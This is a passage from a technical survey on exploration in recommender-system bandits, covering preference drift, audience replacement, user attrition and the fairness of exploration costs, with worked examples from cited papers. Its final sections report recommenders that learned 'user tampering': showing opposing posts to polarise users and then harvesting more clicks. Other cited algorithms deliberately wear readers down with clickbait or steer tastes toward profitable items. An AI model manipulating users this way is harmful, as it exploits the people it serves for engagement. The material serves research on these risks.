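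The exploration phase lasts σ² ln(T)/a² showings, where σ measures the noise in the ratings, T is the number of rounds and a is the smallest of the affinities involved. For σ = 1, a = 0.5 and T = 1,000, that is 28 showings. With η = 0.1, those showings raise a person's affinity for the item from 0.5 to 0.99. Showings meant to find out whether the person liked the item have made them like it much more, but anyone reading the ratings would think the system had learned this person's tastes very well.

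If each person gets the item closest to their tastes, their tastes converge on that item, and people who differed slightly become identical. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". When everyone sees the same random content, the population splits into two camps instead. The model leaves out boredom, which would slow the process for many kinds of content.

### A mix that holds a person in place

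The other objective rewards the system for keeping a person's preferences close to where they started. The reward in each round is pₜ·p₀, the cosine of the angle between the person's current and initial preferences. Among the bandit models in this section, only this objective is designed to protect the user's state.

Always showing the closest item fails, because the person's tastes move to it and stay there. If that item starts at an affinity of 0.95, the system eventually loses 0.05 in every round. Dean and Morgenstern therefore have the system show a random mix of items whose pulls cancel out.

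For example, suppose the catalogue has two films, one 20° to the left of a viewer's tastes and the other 40° to the right. For small η, a film at angle θ pulls the viewer's tastes towards it in proportion to sin 2θ, so the film at 40° pulls about 1.5 times as hard as the film at 20°. The pulls balance if the mix is 61% the nearer film and 39% the farther one.

Balancing the films' effects isn't enough to keep a viewer's tastes in place, because the balance can be unstable. If two films are 50° on either side of the viewer's tastes, showing them equally often balances their effects exactly, but any small lean towards one film grows until the viewer likes that film and dislikes the other. If the films are 30° on either side, a viewer who strays returns to the middle.

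With many items and attributes, the system draws item i with probability αᵢ, and an average showing multiplies p by I + ηS, where S = Σ αᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ. Repeated multiplication turns p towards the direction that S stretches most, its dominant eigenvector. The system therefore needs probabilities that make p₀ the dominant eigenvector. Such probabilities exist if the catalogue meets two conditions:

- p₀ is a weighted sum of items with no negative weights. A disliked item counts as its opposite, because the two move a person in the same way.
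- No item in that sum has too much weight relative to the person's affinity for it. This rules out mixes like the one with films at 50°.

Standard optimisation software can check both conditions and find the mix that brings the person's tastes back fastest. If every film in the catalogue is more violent than a viewer prefers, no mix of films they like will keep their tastes from changing.

With the right mix, regret grows only logarithmically with T. The proof also assumes that people become less sensitive over time, that the system knows p₀ exactly, and that the items in the mix don't point away from one another. The constants in the bound are enormous. For the films at 30°, with one constant at its upper limit of 175, the bound is no better than the worst possible result until after tens of billions of showings. The paper's simulated trials converge, so the bound is probably very loose.

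If people stay equally sensitive, their tastes never settle. With η = 0.1 and the films at 30°, each showing moves the viewer by about 2.3°, and over time they wander about 7° to either side of where they started. This is still much less than the 30° shift from showing one film forever. Strictly alternating the two films would keep the viewer within about 1.2°, so the balance of the mix limits the drift, not its randomness. An epsilon-greedy system's random picks aren't balanced in this way, so they pull people towards whatever direction dominates the catalogue.

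The objective also doesn't measure whether people enjoy what they see. A film that a viewer is completely indifferent to has an affinity of zero, so it doesn't change their tastes at all. A system could get a perfect score by showing them only that film.

### Measuring a moving target

A real system has to estimate p₀ from reactions, and each reaction comes from preferences that earlier items have already moved. But if the system knows the update rule and the step sizes, it can work backwards. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the items shown cover every direction of taste, the reactions determine p₀ locally, meaning no other starting point nearby would have produced the same reactions, though a distant one might have. The result assumes noiseless ratings, and the paper leaves an estimation method to future work.

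Noise matters a lot if the system waits too long. Suppose a viewer starts 60° from film A, and film B is at a right angle to A, on the viewer's side. If the system shows B first, the viewer rates it 0.87. After 20 showings of A, the viewer rates B only 0.25. A system that ignored drift would conclude that the viewer had never cared much for B, but one that knew η = 0.1 could still recover the original 60°. After 40 showings, the rating falls to 0.04. An error of up to 0.05 in that rating could then put the viewer's estimated starting point anywhere from 76° on one side of A to 28° on the other.

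The update rule also suggests a way to measure tastes while changing them less, which Dean and Morgenstern don't pursue. A film at 85° from the viewer's tastes moves them by about 0.5° per showing, compared with 2.7° for a film at 45°. It is also more informative, because a 1° difference in taste changes its rating by 0.017, compared with 0.012 for the film at 45°. In this model, then, a system learns the most about people's tastes, and changes those tastes the least, by showing them things they hardly care about. It would still need one film with a clear rating to tell the viewer apart from someone with exactly opposite tastes. Ordinary exploration rules don't favor films the viewer hardly cares about, because those films earn low ratings.

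Later work handles noise, but with a different model of how tastes change. *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations* (2024) studies how to learn the unknown rules by which a hidden state changes. Each observation is a product of that state and the system's action, as a rating is a product of a person's tastes and the item shown. A tutorial by Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026), *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, describes a further difficulty when the system also tries to steer the state. In standard linear control problems, engineers can design the part that estimates the state separately from the part that acts on it. Here they can't, because what the system shows also determines how much it learns.

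### Learning how people change, to earn more from them

Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, turn this estimation problem into a bandit. The user's hidden state x changes with each recommendation u, and older recommendations gradually lose their effect:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + noise, reward = uₜ·Cxₜ + noise.

The system doesn't know A, B or C. It starts with recommendations chosen by coin tosses, uses the reactions to estimate how past recommendations affect later rewards, and then follows one planned sequence to the end. Both the regret and the number of random recommendations are of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard even with perfect estimates, so the system uses an approximation.

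*Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the regret to order √T by applying UCB to whole blocks of recommendations. The first part of each block replaces the influence of earlier blocks, and the system learns from the rest of the block. The method avoids a long initial random phase.

Both algorithms exploit the user's state. In the simplest case, there is one issue, recommendations are 1 or −1, and A = 0.9, B = 0.1 and C = 1. For a neutral user, who starts at x = 0, the plan that scores highest is to pick either side and never switch. After 20 rounds the user is at 0.88 or −0.88 and still moving toward the extreme, and both directions score equally on the objective. Better exploration here helps the system learn sooner how to move people.

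Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, consider a simpler state, a single number q between 0 and 1 for how happy the user is with the platform. Item i gets a click with probability rᵢq, and showing it changes q to

(1 − λ)q + λbᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the item's appeal to a fully happy user, bᵢ is the happiness that endless repetition would produce, and λ is the speed of change. The equation's form matches experiments at Google in which ad quality changed how often people clicked on later ads.

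Suppose clickbait has r = 0.9 and b = 0.2, a solid article has r = 0.5 and b = 1, and λ = 0.1. A feed of only clickbait settles at a click rate of 18%, and a feed of only solid articles settles at 50%. But if a system that has settled on clickbait tries one solid article, the click rate is only 10%, because the clickbait has already put the reader off. The system would have to show three solid articles in a row before a fourth did better than the clickbait. Khosravi and colleagues prove that standard rules such as UCB can have regret that grows linearly with time, measured against the best sequence.

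The paper's algorithm separates r from b by controlling the reader's mood. To measure r, it shows restorative items until q is close to 1 and then tries the item once. To measure b, it shows the item until q has settled and then keeps showing it to average out the noise. Measuring how much an item harms people therefore exposes them to that harm. In this example, with a million rounds, the algorithm shows about 20 clickbait posts in a row to wear the reader down and then nearly 2,000 more.

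Regret is of order T^(2/3) for moderate λ and √T when λ is close to 1 or far below 1/T. When λ is about 1/T, the paper's algorithm guarantees only about 63% of the best sequence's reward, and finding a better algorithm is an open problem. The system maintains the user's happiness only as far as doing so raises its own reward. When λ = 1, a best plan needs at most two items, and it may alternate between one that restores the user's happiness and one that uses that happiness to earn reward.

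### Which targets a system can learn to reach

Real platforms usually let people choose among several items. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) models this with a system that shows a menu of k items out of n. The person picks one with probability proportional to the item's current score. Scores depend on the person's memory, defined as each item's share of their past choices. The system isn't given the rule that maps memory to scores, and the reward for each item can change arbitrarily.

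Agarwal and Brown prove that a system's regret in this setting must grow linearly if the benchmark is the best fixed way of choosing menus, even when the system knows exactly how the person's preferences work. In some cases, good later rewards depend on an early commitment that the system can't undo.

They therefore use a more modest benchmark, which includes only the mixes of choices that the system could bring about whatever the person's history. Suppose there are three items and menus of two. If the scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the system can get the first item chosen up to two thirds of the time by putting it in every menu. If another history lowers that item's score to 0.4, the limit is one half, so the benchmark excludes a 60% share for it. Against this benchmark, regret of order T^(3/4) is possible, provided that every item always keeps some minimum appeal and that the system can work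 out the person's preferences under any history from their behaviour near one particular history.

The second condition is needed because histories get harder to change as they grow. After 1,000 choices, a new topic needs 1,000 more to make up half of the total. Another new topic would then need 2,000, and repeating this for ten topics would bring the total to about a million. A system that must observe a person in many very different states may therefore need exponentially many rounds.

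In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024), old choices fade from memory. This removes the need for the second condition if memory is long and scores change smoothly with it. If an item's score also stays roughly in line with its share of memory, and memory is long but much shorter than the whole run, the system can compete with almost any mix of choices. Forgetting therefore makes people easier to steer, and the system may be able to get the person to pick the most profitable item nearly every time.

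Without such structure, the problem is hard again. Approximating the reward of the best mix that can sustain itself is NP-hard, even when the system has a full description of the person and the rewards never change. Regret can grow linearly over very long periods when memory is very short, even against the modest benchmark.

In both papers, the system uses the person's state to earn reward. The 2022 paper requires a minimum variety in what the person consumes, measured by entropy, and argues that this also helps the system, because people are hard to draw back from a "rabbit hole". But this requirement doesn't necessarily preserve tastes, since a person who had always loved one genre would have to change to meet it. Measurement also changes people. The 2024 algorithm that can reach almost any mix starts by showing the same k items for a whole memory span, then promotes whatever the person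 has chosen least until their history is even. This largely erases the record of the person's tastes before the algorithm learns them.

*Influencing Bandits* (2024) describes a system explicitly designed to change users' tastes so that more of them prefer a chosen item, A, to its rival, B. The system shows B to users who already prefer A if they dislike B more often than they like A. For example, someone who likes A 60% of the time and dislikes B 80% of the time would see B, because showing B would increase the preference for A more than showing A would.

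### Is the starting point the right thing to keep?

Protecting a person's initial preferences can preserve harmful ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls this "reward lock-in". It describes a man who would hate to see conspiracy theories now but would want them if he came to believe in them. A system that always serves his initial preferences keeps conspiracy theories away from him, but if he already believes in them when he signs up, it shows them to him forever. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's first preferences could likewise encourage the unhealthy thinking that brought the client to therapy. The paper compares eight possible objectives for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either encourages unwanted influence or is so cautious that in many settings the system would do nothing.

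Dean and Morgenstern's mix locks people in, because it pulls them back to p₀ whatever caused their tastes to move. Suppose a course in film history shifts the tastes of the viewer with films at 30° on either side by 20°. With η = 0.1, the mix would undo half of that change in about 15 showings. If the catalogue were rich enough, the system could instead re-centre the mix on the viewer's current tastes. The mix would then no longer pull the viewer back, but the random 2.3° steps would accumulate, typically to about 23° after 100 showings. Balancing the order of the items would reduce this drift, so re-centring seems the better design for anyone who wants people to remain free to change.

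A user may also have no clear initial tastes to preserve. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, and that choosing something can make them value it more. The effect of choosing is most common when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as new users' preferences probably are for most of a catalogue in many cases. For these users, the first recommendations may create part of the p₀ that the system then preserves. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* gives each user a permanent inherent profile as well as a changing one. If people do have an inherent profile, it would be a better target than the first profile the system measures.

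*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a rational choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves. A system that learns only from past preferences gives the future selves no weight, and the paper suggests that updating the system's model of the user quickly could partly prevent lock-in. But a system that follows every change also follows the ones it caused. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from careful thought, and may ignore others. Distinguishing the two requires knowing why a preference changed, which can't be done from ratings alone because a 20° shift looks the same in the data whether a film course or the feed caused it.

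## How does exploration change who uses the system?

In the models discussed so far, the same people keep using the system while their interests or opinions change. Exploration can also cause population drift by affecting who arrives and who leaves.

Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, study arrivals. In their model, each visitor comes once and sees one item, and the site can't tell what the visitor likes. Satisfied visitors attract others like them, as a news site with liberal articles tends to attract more liberals. The chance that the next visitor likes option a is

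λ(a) = (S(a) + θ(a))^α / Σ (S(b) + θ(b))^α,

where S(a) is the number of clicks on option a so far, θ(a) is its initial popularity, and the sum runs over all options b. The exponent α is the strength of the effect. At α = 0, past clicks don't affect who comes. At α = 1, an option with twice the popularity of another attracts twice as many fans, and at α = 2 it attracts four times as many. Visitors who like an option click on it with probability μ(a), and visitors who don't like it never click.

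Suppose the two-topic feed becomes a public site of this kind, with α = 1 and an initial popularity of 1 for each topic. Astronomy fans click on 50% of astronomy posts, and cooking fans click on 30% of cooking posts. Astronomy is the better topic for the site, because an audience of only astronomy fans would produce 0.5 clicks per visit, while an audience of only cooking fans would produce 0.3.

### How one unlucky trial grows under UCB

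UCB can go wrong from the first post:

1. The site shows an astronomy post to someone who doesn't like astronomy, and gets no click. The trial had only a 25% chance of success, since half of visitors like astronomy and half of those click.
2. The site shows a cooking post and gets a click. Cooking's popularity rises to 2, so the chance that the next visitor likes astronomy falls from 1/2 to 1/3.
3. UCB now scores cooking at 2.48 and astronomy at 1.48, so it shows cooking again. After another click, the chance that the next visitor likes astronomy is 1/4.
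4. If UCB tries astronomy at this point, the trial has a 12.5% chance of success, half of what it was at the start. Another miss lowers astronomy's score further and lengthens the wait for the next trial.

The audience shifts toward cooking fans during the wait after the miss, because cooking gets clicks and those clicks bring in cooking fans. The miss itself doesn't drive astronomy fans away.

Shah and colleagues prove that, for any α above zero, UCB has a positive probability of never getting a click on the best option. Its expected regret therefore grows linearly with time.

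The proof depends on how fast the waits between astronomy trials grow. Suppose the site has shown astronomy k times without a click. Astronomy's score is then just its bonus, √(2 ln t / k), and UCB won't show it again until that exceeds cooking's average of about 0.3. This can't happen before round e^(0.045k), which is about round 8,100 after 200 misses and round 77,000 after 250. By then cooking has about 2,400 or 23,000 clicks, so only about one visitor in 2,400 or one in 23,000 likes astronomy. The chance of a click shrinks so fast that its sum over all future trials is finite, which leaves a positive probability that every trial fails. In an ordinary bandit, each trial would have the same 50% chance of a click, so an endless run of misses would have probability zero.

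The theorem doesn't establish how large the probability of total failure is, and in a given case it may be small. If total failure happens, the site can't detect it from its own data, because its estimate that visitors don't click on astronomy is correct for the visitors it now has.

### Keeping the audiences level

More random exploration at the start doesn't solve the problem. Shah and colleagues analyse a rule called random-explore-then-commit, which shows options at random for a fixed number of rounds and then always shows the one with the most clicks. An early lead can still grow during the random phase, because each click attracts more people who like the leading option.

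The paper proposes a rule called Balanced Exploration, which always shows the option with the fewest clicks so far. Once every option has reached a set number of clicks, the rule commits to the one that needed the fewest showings to get there. When users don't click an option, UCB becomes less likely to show it again, whereas Balanced Exploration keeps showing it until its clicks catch up with the others. This keeps the number of fans about equal across options until the site has enough evidence to choose.

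The table shows how regret grows with the number of rounds T, measured against an oracle that always shows the best option. It leaves out constants and, for Balanced Exploration, some slowly growing factors.

| Rule | α = 0 | α between 0 and 1 | α = 1 | α above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | ln T | T | T | T |
| Random-explore-then-commit | ln T | at least T^(1−α) × (ln T)^(α/(1−α)) | at least T^(μ₂/(μ₂ + θμ₁)) | T |
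| Balanced Exploration | ln T | T^(1−α) × (ln T)^α | (ln T)² | (ln T)^α |
| Best possible | ln T | T^(1−α) × (ln T)^α | (ln T)² | (ln T)^α |

Here μ₁ and θ belong to the best option and μ₂ to the runner-up. Even the best rule does worse at α = 1 than in an ordinary bandit. Telling the options apart takes about ln T clicks on the worse one. Those clicks attract fans who keep arriving long after the site has stopped showing that option, which adds another factor of ln T.

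Shah and colleagues simulated the case in the example, with means of 0.5 and 0.3, α = 1 and 30,000 rounds, running each rule 100 times. Random-explore-then-commit did about as badly as UCB, which seems to be due to the risk of a wrong commitment. The random phase lasted about 170 rounds, and by a rough calculation from the model, cooking is ahead at the end of it about one time in six. Committing to cooking then loses about 6,000 clicks. The growth rates alone don't explain the result, because T^0.375, the bound for this case, is smaller than (ln T)² until T passes about a million.

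Balanced Exploration waited until each topic had 49 clicks. On average that takes about 200 showings of astronomy and 330 of cooking, a gap wide enough that the rule would rarely choose the wrong topic. By the same kind of calculation, its regret is about 430 clicks, out of the roughly 15,000 the oracle collects. A variant that drops losing options early has regret that grows at the best possible rate, but it requires knowing α and the initial popularities, and it was sensitive to tuning in the simulation.

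This reliability comes with a worse experience for current visitors, because Balanced Exploration shows the worst option most often. If the site added a third topic whose fans clicked only 3% of the time, Balanced Exploration would show it about 4,900 times before committing.

### A rule that succeeds by replacing the audience

Balanced Exploration holds the audience steady only while it gathers evidence. After that, Shah and colleagues recommend "purposefully shifting the arrivals to a profit-maximizing population". By the end of the simulated run, only about 0.3% of visitors would like cooking. When UCB fails, the audience also ends up with a single taste, but the less profitable one. Low regret in this model therefore means that the site has filled up with the more profitable kind of user. This outcome resembles a toy news environment in which the user base collapses to one type.

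The site has a strong incentive to do this. It would get about 0.19 clicks per visit if it kept its audience balanced forever, compared with nearly 0.5 after the shift. Much of that gap arises because the site can't recognise its visitors and so shows many of them the wrong topic. With good personalisation, it could serve both groups and would have less to gain from losing one.

The model also assumes that the supply of astronomy fans is unlimited and that past clicks never lose their influence. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that future visitors might forget past successes, and that some users might put others off. Either effect could stop the audience from becoming uniform.

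### When exploration drives people away

Users can leave a platform that serves them badly. Bastani, Harsha and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, model a new customer whose tastes the system doesn't know, although it knows how tastes vary among existing customers. The customer stays if a recommendation is worth at least a minimum value, ρ, to them. If it is worth less, they leave for good with probability p.

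In this model, no algorithm can keep everyone. Suppose some people can tolerate only comedies and others only thrillers. The system must choose a person's first film before it learns anything about them, so it will lose some people whichever genre it picks.

Standard exploration rules do much worse. Bastani and colleagues prove that for any rule with the usual long-run guarantees, including UCB and Thompson sampling, there is a catalogue on which it eventually loses every customer. These rules have low regret because they never entirely stop checking options that look worse, but each check on an intolerable option risks losing the customer. If each bad recommendation has a p = 10% chance of driving a customer away, about half of customers have left after seven and 99% after 44. Greedy choice can also fail, because noisy feedback leads it to recommend unsuitable items by mistake.

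The same reasoning applies to epsilon-greedy. With p at 10% and ε at 0.1, the random picks alone give a customer who finds half of the catalogue intolerable a 0.5% chance of leaving in each round. Half of such customers would be gone after about 140 rounds, even if all the non-random recommendations suited them.

The result about losing everyone concerns the worst case. The proof uses a catalogue of unrelated products, where the system can't learn a customer's tastes from acceptable items alone. In a catalogue with many similar items, the system could learn more with less risk.

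Bastani and colleagues' solution is to limit exploration before the customer arrives. Their Constrained Bandit works in two steps:

1. It selects a set of products that many customers are likely to tolerate, with no two products further apart in their attributes than a distance γ.
2. It runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, such as UCB, on that set only.

A larger γ makes the set more likely to contain the customer's favourite, but also more likely to contain something that drives them away. In one simplified case the best value is γ = 1 − ρ√d, where ρ is the customer's minimum and d is the number of attributes. With four attributes, raising the minimum from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the best γ from 0.6 to 0.2, so the system should explore much less when customers are somewhat pickier.

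The test used 1,000 simulated customers, with tastes based on real film ratings, who could each see up to 100 recommendations. When an intolerable film had a 1% chance of driving a customer away, restricting the set of films made little difference to how long customers stayed. When the chance was 10%, customers stayed 1.8 times as long as with the standard methods, and when every intolerable film drove the customer away, they stayed 2.3 times as long. In a separate test with invented data, updating the restricted set frequently with new feedback made customers leave sooner, because the system reacted to noise.

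The method keeps mainstream customers by giving up on "tail" customers with unusual tastes. This could be self-reinforcing, though the paper doesn't model that effect. The system chooses its restricted set using the tastes of existing customers, so once people with unusual tastes have left, the next set may suit such people even less.

Drift is also harder to compare across exploration strategies when users leave. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, random recommendations slowed the drift of users' interests, but a real random feed may also drive away the people it suits least. A study that measured drift only among users who stayed would compare a different group of people under each strategy.

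### How much exploration is too much?

UCB explores too little in the model of Shah and colleagues, because a bad recommendation loses only one visit and the larger danger is abandoning an option before the users who like it arrive. It explores too much in the model of Bastani and colleagues, because a bad recommendation can end a long relationship with a user. A site that depends on passing visitors might therefore need more exploration than a subscription service.

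It is less clear how often real users leave because of bad recommendations. Bastani and colleagues looked at seven email campaigns that an airline sent to all 130,510 customers in their sample. Customers were more likely to click in the seventh campaign if the sixth had been relevant to them, even after adjusting for the relevance of the seventh. The effect was small, with a one-point rise in the sixth campaign's relevance score adding about 0.15 percentage points to a baseline click rate of about 2.6%. The researchers call the evidence suggestive. Another reason for caution is that they estimated relevance from each customer's past clicks, so a high score may partly identify people who click on most emails.

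If a user's patience varies, the timing of exploration matters as well as the amount. *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2022) models users who end a visit after bad experiences but may come back later. In its simplest case, a user leaves after disliking two items in a row. Suppose the best type of video pleases this user 90% of the time and another type 80%. Showing the second type once reduces the expected number of likes by one if the user enjoyed the previous video, but by ten if they disliked it, because a second dislike would end the visit.

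The algorithm therefore adds UCB's bonus after a liked item and subtracts it after a disliked one, so it explores while the user is content and chooses safer items when the user is close to leaving. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, and in simulations of 20,000 visits it was lower than UCB's. This rule lets a system explore without losing users, but it doesn't limit the system's influence on them, because it also makes visits longer.

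Departures also change what the system can infer about the people who remain. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, give an example in which users leave after their first skipped article:

| | Type x (40% of users) | Type y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Clicks on category 2 | 40% | 39% |

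The best plan starts with category 2, which suits the average newcomer. Type x users are slightly more likely to stay after each article, so their share of the remaining users grows, and the system should switch to category 1 at about the seventh article. A system that always shows the same category therefore has regret that grows linearly with the number of users. Linear regret can still be negligible in practice. Here, fewer than one user in 200 reaches the switch, so it adds only 10 to 20 clicks per million users compared with always showing category 2.

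These models also tend to assume that revenue and user engagement are aligned. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) criticises earlier work, including both of these papers, for this assumption. If the most profitable items also drive people away, protecting revenue wouldn't necessarily protect users from bad recommendations.

### Who pays for exploration?

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. On a personalised platform, much of this burden falls on newcomers, because the system has the least data about them. According to Bastani and colleagues, the usual method needs on the order of d × ln n ratings before it can personalise for a new customer, where n is the number of products. For the film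 data, with five attributes and about 9,000 films, that is roughly 46 ratings, but 15% of users had given fewer than 27. Users who leave that early have gone through exploration but received little of its benefit.

Exploration can also harm some groups more than others. Raghavan and colleagues show this with a system that directs drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. In the minority, one in twenty drivers can use either bridge, and the rest can use only the bottom one. A UCB-style system quickly learns about the top bridge from the majority, so it sends the drivers who have a choice over the bottom bridge to learn more about it. If the top bridge is faster, these drivers lose time because of the majority, since a system that served only the minority would send them over the top bridge. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence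 helps them instead. No algorithm can guarantee the better result in both cases.

The harm in this example is small, however. The two bridges differ in value by 1/√T, where T is the number of trips, so over a million trips the 2,500 drivers with a choice could lose at most 2.5 units in total, or about the value of five trips. Baek and Farias call the example "somewhat pathological" in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) because the gap depends on the length of the run. They find that with a fixed gap and enough time, one group's presence doesn't harm the other. Raghavan and colleagues also show that the harm nearly disappears under a greedy algorithm if the options vary enough from user to user, because the system then learns what it needs without deliberate exploration.

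Baek and Farias identify a more persistent imbalance. Groups A and B share one option, and each also has a better option of its own. The system has to test the shared option to establish that it is worse. Suppose its click rate is 30%, while A's own option has a rate of 40% and B's has 60%. Each test loses 0.1 clicks on average when the user is from A and 0.3 when the user is from B, so a system that minimises total regret runs all its tests on A, the group with the worse alternative. Baek and Farias prove that every regret-optimal rule, including a standard form of UCB, assigns tests this way whenever possible.

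The standard formula for the number of tests gives a sense of the scale over a million rounds:

| How the groups share the tests | Clicks lost by A | Clicks lost by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns separately | 64 | 23 | 87 |
| Lowest total regret | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Nash bargaining | 60 | 11 | 71 |

A is no worse off than it would be alone, but B gets the entire benefit of sharing data. The last row uses a solution from bargaining theory that Baek and Farias recommend, which maximises the product of the two groups' gains from cooperating. B then takes about 38 of the 640 tests, which reduces the system's total by about seven clicks. They also applied the method to real data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Trying a wrong dose can do serious harm, because the right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They found that the method balanced the benefits across racial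 and age groups with a small increase in total regret. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that some groups of patients may bear more of the burden of exploration, and notes that most research on fairness in bandits has studied fairness to the options rather than to the people.

Both models of how exploration burdens each group assume that the groups keep arriving at the same rate. If one in ten people shown the poor option left, the plan with the lowest total regret would drive away 64 people from A and nobody from B, while the bargaining solution would drive away about 60 from A and 4 from B. In both cases the audience would shift towards B, and the system would learn more slowly what suits members of A because fewer of them would remain.

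## What does exploration teach a system about influencing its users?

A recommender optimized for later clicks can sometimes get more of them by changing its users, but it first has to learn that this works. In most of the simulations so far, random trials affected drift only by changing what people saw. For this kind of recommender, the same trials also provide evidence about which recommendations make people click more later, so exploration can teach it to cause drift.

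### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define this danger with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others. Each recommendation affects the user's opinions, which the system can't observe. Those opinions affect the user's later clicks, which are the system's reward. User tampering means changing users' opinions through recommendations to raise long-run engagement. A system can learn to do this whenever the causal path from recommendations through opinions to clicks exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it exists at nearly every step for any system that earns reward from user behaviour and accounts for the later effects of its choices.

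Researchers had already proposed remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that computes its reward, but these remedies don't apply to user tampering. In user tampering, the system changes the user, and a click is still worth one point. The remedies also require that the hidden variable, here the users' opinions, has no direct effect on what the system observes next, but a recommender can't personalise without observing something those opinions affect.

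Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on a simulated political feed. At each of 30 steps, the system shows a left-wing, centrist or right-wing post and earns one point for a click. A strongly left-wing user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each right-wing post shown to this user multiplies their click rate on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages 1.055, up to a maximum rate of 75%. Left-wing posts raise right-wing users' click rate on right-wing posts in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed these effects, based on research in which exposure to opposing views often made people more polarised.

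The system used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total future reward from each action in each state. The state here was the number of posts of each kind that the system had shown and the number that the user had clicked. After training, the system treated left-wing users as follows:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the run, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's side.
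2. For the next quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts. The user rarely clicked them, but they made the user more left-wing.
3. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts.

Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist user, whom no post could polarise, got posts roughly in proportion to their tastes. The system applied the same plan to four kinds of user that were not in its training data, and it learned the plan again each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

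In the model, polarising the user early increases total clicks, but the benefit stops about halfway through. Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately, but raises the click rate on later left-wing posts from 40% to 42.2%. This gains 0.022 clicks at each remaining step, so it is worthwhile if at least 14 steps remain. A system that knew the user's side from the start would do best by showing about ten right-wing posts followed by 20 left-wing ones, which would get about 14.6 clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing posts.

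A learner can find this plan one post at a time, because each right-wing post raises the run's total clicks on its own. One such post at the start adds about 0.34 clicks. Chance typically moves a run's total by about 2.6 clicks, so the learner would need around 500 runs with the extra post and 500 without it to detect the difference, which is very little data for a platform with millions of users.

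Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report how often the learner explored during training, so their experiment can't show how much exploration the discovery took. They chose a simple form of Q-learning, without a neural network, because it provably converges to the best policy. That guarantee requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, and the experiment has about 1.9 million states. It also requires the state to include everything relevant, but the state in this experiment omits the user's opinions.

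Tampering also gained few extra clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with random recommendations and with a simple rule that showed random posts for ten steps, then showed whichever kind had the highest click rate so far. The simple rule got about as many clicks as the learned policy. For the strongly left-wing user, a rough calculation gives about 11.6 clicks for the learned policy and about the same for the simple rule when it identifies the user's side correctly.

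This is partly because the simple rule also polarises people. Its random phase includes about three right-wing posts, which raise this user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to about 48%. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the learner kept arriving at the tampering policy when a safer one did nearly as well. The same comparison means that a designer could have ruled out the tampering policy here and lost few clicks.

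### When a changed user is worth no more

A learning system has an incentive to change its users only if the change makes them more valuable to it. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which changing users mostly does not make them more valuable. Each user has a belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), which moves towards content close to it and away from content far from it. Users who click too seldom may leave. The chance of a click depends on the distance between the content and the user's belief, so an extreme user with suitable content clicks no more than a moderate one. Sparr tested five recommenders on 1,000 simulated users for up to 500 steps.

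| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left | Effect on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% | Barely changed |
| Simple baseline: 25 exploratory picks, then the user's favourite kind | 61% | 20% | Gathered in seven narrow ranges |
| Learner with reward for every click | 60% | 15% | Gathered around −0.5 and 0.25 |
| Learner with reward only for clicks on extreme content | 59% | 18% | Moved to about −0.8 and 0.8 |
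| Learner with reward only for clicks on moderate content | 51% | 23% | Moved towards the middle |

The learner rewarded for every click planned ahead, as the one in the political feed did, but it gathered people around the population's two existing peaks rather than pushing them to the extremes. It also earned no more clicks than the simple baseline. Learning to plan ahead therefore doesn't lead to polarisation unless polarised users produce more reward.

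When Sparr rewarded only clicks on extreme content, the learner did find a way to change people. It began with mildly slanted posts, which people clicked, and moved on to extreme ones after those clicks had made their beliefs easier to shift. The learner needed longer training to find this policy, and nearly half of the centrist users left. Sparr considers the lost clicks and users a strong argument against running such a system. However, the learner's click rate was only one percentage point below that of a learner rewarded for every click, a difference that wouldn't deter someone who wanted the political effect.

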